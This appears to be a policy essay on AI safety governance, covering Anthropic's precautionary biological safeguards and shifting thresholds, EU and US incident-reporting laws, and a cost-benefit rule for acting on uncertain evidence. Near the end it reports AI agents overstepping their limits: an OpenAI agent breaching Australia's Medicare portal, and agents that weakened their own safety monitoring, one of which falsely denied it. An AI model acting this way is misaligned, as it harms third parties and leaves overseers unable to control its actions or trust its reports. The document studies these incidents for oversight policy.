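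Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 was easier because it had prepared. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to put stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary, because it wanted to have them ready and to improve them through use. By May 2025 it therefore did not have to choose between delaying the model and releasing it without the protections. It could also reverse the decision, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

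### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence nine months later by testing whether AI models helped beginners do real laboratory work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a standard laboratory virus carrying a gene for a fluorescent protein. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Opus 4 with the safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured what the model could do without the main ASL-3 safeguard. The staff who judged the results did not know each participant's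 group.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant at the conventional threshold (two-proportion test, z of about 1.7). Participants with AI also tended to get further. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

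This trial is too small to show that the precaution was unnecessary. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Suppose that "significantly help" means doubling a novice's chance of success. Because the interval includes both 1 and 2, a critic could not use the trial to prove that the models helped at all, and Anthropic could not use it to rule out a doubling. With these data, the safeguards would be off if the critic had the burden of proof and on if Anthropic had it.

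Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, much higher than the rates they observed. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

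The trial provides good evidence against the most alarming forecasts. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, to complete the core tasks, but four did. The results are hard to reconcile with AI raising the completion rate by more than about seven percentage points over eight weeks.

Real attackers could do better or worse than the participants. They would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine all the steps, which the trial did not require. But they might also have more than eight weeks, more scientific training and more skill at using AI. The participants had four hours of instruction in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. The models have also improved a great deal since then. (One of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI developers.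 It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.)

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Models can evidently help novices answer difficult biology questions without helping them nearly as much in the laboratory. Most of Anthropic's 2025 tests were closer to these computer-based tasks, so they probably overstated how much Opus 4 would help a novice in a laboratory. They were still the best evidence available at the time, and if Anthropic had waited for a trial like Hong's, several newer models would have replaced Opus 4 before it made a decision.

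### The cost of the safeguards

Precaution mostly burdens people doing legitimate biology. If one biology conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, a classifier that caught 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 0.5% of the others would block more than 500 harmless conversations for each dangerous one it caught.

Anthropic seems to have had this problem with a later model, Claude Fable 5. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated outside tests of how models respond to biology questions after release, which system cards do not cover. In early November, the share of harmless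 questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

The benefit of a safeguard is harder to measure, because nobody can count the attacks it prevents. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. If that account is right, somebody was at least doing the kind of work the company feared. But these were scientists, so the case provides little evidence about novices.

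### Thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and its earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, and wrote that Opus 5.5's remaining weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

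Reaching the lower threshold therefore restricts who can use a model's biological abilities but does not prevent the model's release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, but organisations that want Mythos for biomedical or security research have to apply.

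OpenAI has a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability under that framework. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* explains that OpenAI activated the associated safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. By then, OpenAI was following much the same standard as Anthropic for dangers of this kind.

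Anthropic has been less cautious about CB-2 than it was about Opus 4 in 2025, when it applied the stricter rules because it was uncertain about a threshold. In June 2026 it placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but considered this much less clear than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. The 2026 judgements may well be correct, but a developer has less to prove if it can treat a model as below the threshold while still uncertain.

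The definition of CB-2 has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' terms, reports that the threshold used to cover models that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. It now covers only models that could effectively replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among the changes to the policy. The change matters a good deal because a model can be very useful to experts long before it can replace them.

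In November 2026, expert teams tested Mythos 5.2 in two exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first exercise and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model overestimated how novel its ideas were. These results look close to the threshold or past it if the threshold is defined by how much the model assists experts, but not if it is defined by whether the model can replace the best ones. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

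Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews these system cards in detail, agreed with that conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. But Mowshowitz wanted to know what higher number would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

### A developer judging its own model

Anthropic and OpenAI each write the threshold for their own models, choose the tests, interpret the results and can revise the threshold later. Both earn money by releasing models and lose customers when safeguards block legitimate work, so they have a reason to read a borderline result favourably. This can happen without bad faith. OpenAI's staff seem to have sincerely believed that the user trial outweighed the testers' doubts.

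Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns whether AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. Anthropic's September system card reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. In November METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. METR's estimate can be interpreted either way, because it is just under a doubling but its range includes one.

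The companies mainly reply that they bring in outsiders and publish their reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as external evaluators that tested the model before release. Anthropic can also point to Opus 4, where it accepted extra costs that its evidence did not clearly require. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of its own mistake. Developers know their models better than anyone else, and they have a good reason to keep some biological results secret. Anthropic withheld details of the attacks it was most worried about to avoid encouraging them.

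But outside testing is only a partial answer. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. The evaluation covered AI research, not biology, and METR stated that it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The findings are useful evidence about the model but cannot confirm that Anthropic applied its own rules correctly.

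Mowshowitz had already raised this problem with an earlier model in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for making such decisions "is breaking down". More independent auditors and legal duties to disclose results could help, but Anthropic could fix part of the problem without either. Before the next round of expert exercises, it could write down the result that would make it treat a model as CB-2, such as a feasibility score of six from any team. It could also write down a lower score that would require a second exercise run by outsiders. If publishing those numbers would help an attacker, it could give them to an outside evaluator before the tests begin.

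## Laws and pledges that say when a fault must be reported or corrected

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves what to do about uncertain test results and when to tell the public. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that limit this discretion by setting deadlines for companies to report serious faults. Only the EU law directly requires a company to correct the fault, and that duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

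### From monitoring to recall in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of some regulated products.

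The European Commission publishes the Act online, article by article. The four articles below cover the steps from monitoring to a forced recall.

| Article | Who has to act | Trigger | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Article 72* | Provider | None, because the duty lasts for the system's lifetime | Collect and analyse data on performance, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements |
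| *Article 73* | Provider | A causal link between the system and a serious incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one | Report to the national authority, investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action |
| *Article 20* | Provider | The provider considers, or has reason to consider, that the system breaks the Act's requirements | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
| *Article 79* | National authority | "Sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk | Evaluate it and, if it breaks the rules, order a correction within 15 working days at most |

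If the company does not correct the system in time, the authority can restrict it, withdraw it from the national market or recall it. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object.

None of these triggers requires proof that the system caused harm, and Article 20 does not require any harm at all. If a provider promises 95% accuracy in its documentation and monitoring shows 88%, it probably has to act even if nobody has been hurt. The American federal rule has a much weaker trigger for poor performance.

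A provider must usually report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is ten days if someone has died, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. A provider that does not yet know enough can send an incomplete report first. After receiving a report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

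Correcting a fault quickly can make it harder to find out what caused it. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must tell the authority before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates and configuration changes as possible alterations. OpenAI made this kind of change when it revised ChatGPT's standing instructions on a Sunday night to reduce flattery. But the provider does not have to wait for permission, so it could send the authority a short message, save a copy of the faulty version and fix the system the same evening.

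### What counts as a serious incident

*Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" covers systems that only advise a human. In one example from the draft guidance, a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. An American agency could exempt a system like this if its output was not a principal basis for the decision.

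The draft guidance seems to interpret a reasonable likelihood as "more probable than not". If so, a provider that thinks there is a 30% chance its system contributed to a serious injury does not yet have to report it. The rule for deaths is stricter. The provider must report as soon as it "suspects" a causal relationship, and a 30% chance is surely enough for suspicion.

Discrimination is harder to classify. The Commission wants companies to report only infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. Errors by the British police software might be reportable if an EU force used it, but the guidance does not define "frequently". A provider with results like those of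 the Amsterdam pilot could reasonably argue for or against reporting them, because the disparity might be due to chance and, even if real, might not break any law.

The draft also excludes incidents that result from unexpected user errors. This is fair to a company whose customer ignores the instructions in a way nobody could foresee, but it also gives providers a reason to blame the operator. For example, a provider could call the British investigators' overreliance on face matches an unexpected error, even though it was fairly predictable.

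### Which parts apply now

The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers, including Article 20. These provisions now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

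Articles 72, 73 and 79 are in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone, so providers have formally had to report serious incidents since August. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are not yet in force. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for incident reporting too. That seems the more practical reading, though it is not in the amending regulation. The bank still lists the Commission's guidance on incidents as a draft, although the Act required the final version by August 2025.

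Article 79 applies to any AI system that presents a risk, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* lists it as in force since 2 August 2026. A national authority could therefore open an evaluation now, but it would have fewer binding requirements to check than Article 79 suggests, because most of those for high-risk systems have no legal force yet.

Even in 2028 the Act will not cover every high-risk system. Under the amending regulation, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without reporting incidents under the Act. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. It spares companies the cost of certifying old products, but it may also discourage repairs, since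 a company that significantly redesigns a faulty tool must then meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### General-purpose models

Different rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce that duty since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

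The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents for companies that sign it, which include OpenAI and Anthropic. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

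Signatories, unlike American carmakers, also have to look for incidents. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must monitor sources such as news reports and research papers, and give users and other companies a way to report problems.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom had earlier vetoed a more ambitious bill and then convened an expert group. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

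The definition of a "critical safety incident" is much narrower than the EU's. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, lists four kinds:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
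4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53, but would have five days to report it under the European code.

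New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and her office said it builds on California's framework. The table compares the two state laws with the European code.

| | European code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 2 to 15 days after awareness of the model's involvement | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
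| Urgent cases | Two days for critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The normal deadline is already short |
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish incident reports | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly reports from the new office |
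| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's penalty of up to $1 million, a figure also given by BillTrack50 (2025), is small for these companies. For a developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* identifies the attorney general as the official who can seek the penalty.

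Neither state law sets a deadline for fixing a fault. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must explain how they respond to critical incidents. If a company's framework promises to suspend a dangerous model, leaving that model running can therefore break the law. This makes voluntary policies such as Anthropic's partly enforceable, though it gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

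In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself cancel a state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Under SB 53, California can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent.

### One fault under four sets of rules

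When a report is due depends heavily on which event starts the reporting period, as a hypothetical case shows. A company sells a system, built on its own frontier model, that ranks emergency calls. On day 0 the company hears that an ambulance arrived late and a caller suffered a serious injury. On day 3 its engineers think it more likely than not that the model escaped its operators' control and lowered the priority of the call. On day 20 they confirm it. In this example, all the EU rules and the New York law are in force.

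| Rule | Latest report if the suspicion on day 3 counts | Latest report if only confirmation counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Day 18, though the report is due "immediately" after day 3 | The Act does not allow the provider to wait |
| European code | Day 18 | The code does not allow the company to wait |
| California | Day 18 | Day 35 |
| New York | Day 6 | Day 23 |

If the caller had died, the European deadlines would move to day 13. If other callers were still in imminent danger, California would require the company to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours of discovering the danger, which could be day 4.

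The European dates assume that the reporting period starts when the company suspects its system. A stricter reading would start it on day 0 and make the report due by day 15. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, supports the later start, saying the deadlines run once the provider knows of a potential incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood of a link between its system and the incident. The later start makes sense because, if the same fault had shut down a power station, the stricter reading would require a report by day 2, before the company had any reason to suspect its software.

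The American dates are less certain because SB 53 does not specify whether a company "discovers" an incident when it suspects the cause or when it confirms it. A cautious company would report by day 18, but another could delay its report by investigating slowly. New York's deadline is shorter, but the governor's office described it as starting when the developer determines that an incident occurred. Under the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, the deadline could also start at a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred, which would leave much less room for delay.

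Under the EU rules, if the company reported on day 3, the national authority would have to take appropriate measures by day 10. The company would have to investigate without delay. Article 20 would also require it to correct or disable the system as soon as it had reason to think the system broke the Act's requirements, which might also be on day 3. California would require no correction beyond what the company had promised in its own framework.

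### Testing, auditors and the White House accord

The US federal government has mostly relied on agreements with companies. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, since renamed, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Trump administration moved further towards having the government test models before release.

With government testing, companies would no longer be the only judges of their own models. Its effect would depend on whether the government could delay a release after a bad result. Testing is a poor substitute for incident reporting. A tester might find that a model tends to break into systems it has not been asked to touch, but would not learn about a break-in that happened a month after release.

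On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

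The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. This need not matter much, since an auditor can spend January learning how a company works, but it would if the company and its auditor chose the criteria for the first audits themselves, as happened with some of New York's hiring audits. An auditor could be especially useful for incidents, by checking a company's internal records against what the company has reported. The public would benefit only if the auditor could publish its findings or had to report them to a regulator.

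### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had misbehaved. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Outsiders could not have counted these cases if OpenAI had kept quiet, and it deserves some credit for publishing them. The count does not show that its agents are worse than those of a company that has published nothing.

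In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, at least two months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

SB 53 would probably not have required a report of the breach. Its direct effects were minor, far below the law's threshold for catastrophic harm, and no deaths or injuries were reported. The breach could have qualified only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. New York's law was not yet in force, and the postponed European rules cover high-risk systems, which a general software agent usually is not.

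The European code is the most likely to have required a report. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, even if no one is hurt. If the breach counted as serious, and OpenAI learned of its model's role in June, a report would have been due by early July at the latest. Both conditions are open to argument, and so is whether the code covers an incident in Australia. Even if it does, OpenAI would have had to report to the AI Office, and the code does not require anyone to tell the Australian government.

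Data-breach law has a similar gap. Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information that they hold, so the duty falls on the portal's owner, which cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. In this case, the company whose agent got in was better placed to know about it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, separates harm that AI systems cause from attacks on those systems. A breach by an agent belongs to the first group but looks to its victim like any other cyberattack, so it could easily go unreported both as an AI incident and as a cyberattack.

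The law could require a developer that learns its agent has entered someone else's system without permission to tell the owner within 72 hours, however small the damage. This rule would have covered the Medicare case, and lawmakers could write it without defining a catastrophe or deciding how dangerous the model was.

Two later cases fit California's definition better. On 20 October OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). SB 53 covers models that use deception to subvert monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. On that account it could conclude that it had nothing to report,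 but an outsider could just as reasonably think that an unexplained false denial should be reported to the state. Under SB 53, the company makes the first judgement, and a wrong one may never come to light unless an employee or a member of the public reports the incident.

### Over-reporting, secrecy and security

Companies object that low thresholds would overwhelm regulators with reports. The European Commission shares this concern, and limits the duty to serious incidents partly to avoid reports that need no action. If a company investigates 200 suspected incidents a year, confirms 20, and has to report every suspicion, nine in ten reports will be false alarms. At two hours each, the extra 180 reports would take one official about nine weeks to read. The authority would hear of the 20 real incidents 17 days earlier, if the dates in the ambulance case are typical. That is worthwhile for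 one company, but with 500 such companies the authority would need about 100 more officials.

Short first reports would reduce the burden. The authority could sort them by severity and ask for details only where it needed them. The European rules allow something similar by accepting incomplete initial reports. Lawmakers can also set a lower threshold for the worst harms, as the EU has done for deaths.

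Businesses also complain about having to report the same event several times, as Taylor Wessing notes. The complaint is fair where two authorities need the same facts. Article 73 already addresses it by requiring reports only of fundamental-rights incidents for listed high-risk uses if another EU law imposes equivalent reporting. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, though some companies may fear it will be treated as one.

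Deciding what to keep secret is harder. A detailed account of how an agent entered a health portal could help someone else do the same before the owner has fixed the vulnerability, and an account of a model's failure can reveal how the company built it. These risks are good reasons to delay publication or leave out technical details, but weak reasons to delay a confidential report to a regulator. They don't justify any delay in telling the victim, who needs the information to fix the vulnerability.

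California has largely accommodated these objections. Incident reports are exempt from its public records law, and the yearly summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law covers only a handful of companies, so an anonymised total could be almost useless to outsiders. A reader who learns only that the state reviewed three incidents cannot tell whether one company had all three, or whether anyone fixed the faults.

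California's law lets developers remove sensitive passages from their safety frameworks, but they have to describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years. The state could apply the same rule to reports of individual incidents. The European code already asks companies to list the dates, the harm and their response separately from the technical analysis of the cause. A regulator could publish those three items for each incident once the immediate danger has passed, and keep the analysis confidential.

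## How much evidence should be needed before acting

The European, Californian and New York laws set deadlines in days but differ on how strong a suspicion must be before the count begins. The other cases raise the same question. The table below compares all seven, with Waymo cars passing stopped school buses as the example for vehicles.

| Case | Measurement | When the public learned | Who could act | Trigger | Step taken | Delay |
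|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's welfare model | Wrongful flags by group; accuracy against caseworkers | November 2023 in outline, June 2025 in detail | The city | Poor pilot results, with no fixed limit | Stopped the pilot | Three to four months after the pilot |
| British police face searches | Wrong candidates by group at five thresholds | December 2025 | Police chiefs, Home Office | Laboratory findings | Stricter threshold, reversed after a month | No lasting fix after more than two years |
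| US federal agencies | Mostly whether safeguards existed | In inventories, often late | Agencies, OMB | A missing safeguard after 3 April 2026 | Paused, retired or reclassified some systems | One year allowed; later compliance often unclear |
| New York hiring tools | Selection rates by sex and race | When an employer posts its audit, if it does | Employers; the city if an audit is missing | A missing audit, not a low ratio | None required for a low ratio | No deadline |
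| Waymo and school buses | Violations on video | Autumn 2025 | Waymo, NHTSA | Waymo's monitoring; for NHTSA, a news report | Software update, then a recall | Eight weeks from an incident Waymo noticed to the finished update |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Users' approval; help with weapons-related tasks | Within days; at release | The developers | Flattery in actual use; a danger not ruled out | Restored the earlier version; added safeguards | A few days; none |
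| Reporting laws | Serious incidents; in the EU also performance | In yearly summaries or not at all | Companies, public authorities | Suspicion or confirmation, depending on the law | A report; in the EU also a correction | 24 hours to 15 days, from different starting points |

The strength of the evidence does little to explain these outcomes. The British police had the clearest proof of a disparity and still lack a lasting fix. Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after a pilot too small to prove discrimination, and Anthropic added safeguards without proof of danger. Seven cases are too few to show why, but the people in charge seem to have cared at least as much about what they would lose by acting or not acting as about the evidence.

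### Comparing the cost of a step with the harm it prevents

Whether evidence is strong enough depends on what somebody proposes to do about it. Let C be the cost of a corrective step, including any benefits of the system that people lose. Let H be the harm that the step would prevent if the fault is real. An operator that takes the step pays C whether or not there is a fault. An operator that does nothing faces an expected harm of p × H, where p is the probability that the fault is real. The step is therefore worth taking when:

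p × H > C, or p > C / H

The invented tax agency's program wrongly flagged 12% of honest taxpayers in one group and 9% in the other. Suppose a real gap would cause $2 million of harm over the coming year, and each of these steps would prevent all of it.

| Step | Cost | Probability of a real fault that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Test more people, and repair the program if the gap is confirmed | $20,000 | 1% |
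| Have an inspector check every flag before a letter goes out | $100,000 | 5% |
| Abandon the program | $1,000,000 | 50% |

If the probability of a fault is 10%, the agency should test further or have inspectors check the flags, but it should not abandon the program. An official who acts only on proven faults would order neither the tests nor the checks. Graded steps let the agency start with inexpensive measures and do more if the evidence gets stronger.

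Few steps prevent all the harm, so the cost of a step should be compared with the harm it would prevent. If inspectors catch 80% of the wrongful flags, their work prevents $1.6 million of harm and is justified when the probability of a fault is at least about 6%, rather than 5%. With the inspectors in place, only $400,000 of harm would remain, so spending $1 million to abandon the program would not be justified even if the fault were certain. A probability above C/H shows that a step is better than doing nothing, but another step may be better.

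The rule also shows which numbers an operator needs to collect. When British forces complained about lost leads, they were arguing that C was high, but nobody had counted how many of those leads were correct.

### Why 95% confidence is not a rule for action

The usual standard of statistical significance limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real effect. This is sensible for research findings, because other scientists will build on them and a researcher with an unclear result can collect more data before drawing a conclusion. A tax agency cannot suspend judgement in the same way, because honest taxpayers keep receiving the letters if it keeps using the program while it waits.

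The 5% significance convention also sets the same threshold whatever the corrective step costs. A significant result at that level does not mean there is a 95% chance that the fault is real. Even if it did, requiring that much certainty would make sense only for a step that cost 95% as much as the harm it prevented.

To estimate the probability of a fault, the agency also needs to know how common such faults are. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that a program either treats the groups alike or has a true gap of three points. The agency's result (z of 1.55) is about 3.3 times as likely if the gap is real. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the test by this number:

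odds after the test = odds before the test × 3.3

If one in ten such programs has the gap, this result multiplies the odds that the program has it by about 3.3, raising the probability from 10% to about 27%. The result is not statistically significant, but it easily justifies the two less burdensome steps.

A statistically significant result can also be weak grounds for an expensive step. A z-score of 2 is at most about 7.4 times as likely when there is a real gap as when there is none. If only one program in 100 has such a gap, the probability that a program with this result has one is at most about 7%.

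### Harms that fall on other people

The rule adds up costs and harms no matter who bears them, but operators have little reason to do the same. If the tax agency bears only a tenth of the harm from its mistakes, it will behave as if H were $200,000. It will then test further only when the probability reaches 10%, have inspectors check the flags only when it reaches 50%, and never abandon the program. The latest *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes this as a market failure in which companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. Someone other than the operator should therefore set the trigger, or at least be able to challenge it.

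An accurate total of savings and losses can still hide an injustice. A program might save a million taxpayers $3 each while costing 200 innocent people $10,000 each. The savings exceed the losses by $1 million, but that is a poor justification for the harm to the 200. Laws against discrimination exist partly because the majority's savings should not excuse every harm to a minority. The rule is most useful for deciding when to act before the law requires it. It does not allow an operator to break the law whenever correction is expensive.

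### Harms that nobody can price or undo

An agency can repay money with interest but cannot give back a night in a cell, and people disagree about how to value that night in dollars. They can often decide whether to act without settling the disagreement. Suppose one person values the harm from a suspected fault at $2 million and another values it at $20 million. A step that costs $100,000 is justified for the first person if the chance that the fault is real is at least 5%, and for the second if it is at least 0.5%. If both think the chance is 10%, both should support the step.

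The rule becomes much less reliable for catastrophes. A $1 million safeguard against $10 billion of damage is justified once the probability of that damage reaches one in 10,000, but nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider such estimates meaningless for artificial general intelligence because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

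This is a good reason to distrust exact figures, but officials still have to decide. An official who rejects the $1 million safeguard is acting as if the probability were below one in 10,000, and has no better data for that belief. On the other hand, people can imagine a disaster large enough to justify almost any safeguard. It seems reasonable to ask for what Anthropic had for Claude Opus 4, which was a specific account of how the harm would happen and some evidence that the system could do part of what causing that harm would require.

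For ordinary faults, people who disagree widely about probabilities can still agree on a first step. Suppose the tax agency thinks 1% of such programs have a three-point gap, while its critics think 30% do. After the same test result, the agency should put the probability at about 3% and its critics at about 59%. Both figures are above the 1% that justifies more testing, so the two sides can agree on that, though they will disagree about having inspectors check every flag and about abandoning the program.

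### When waiting is worthwhile

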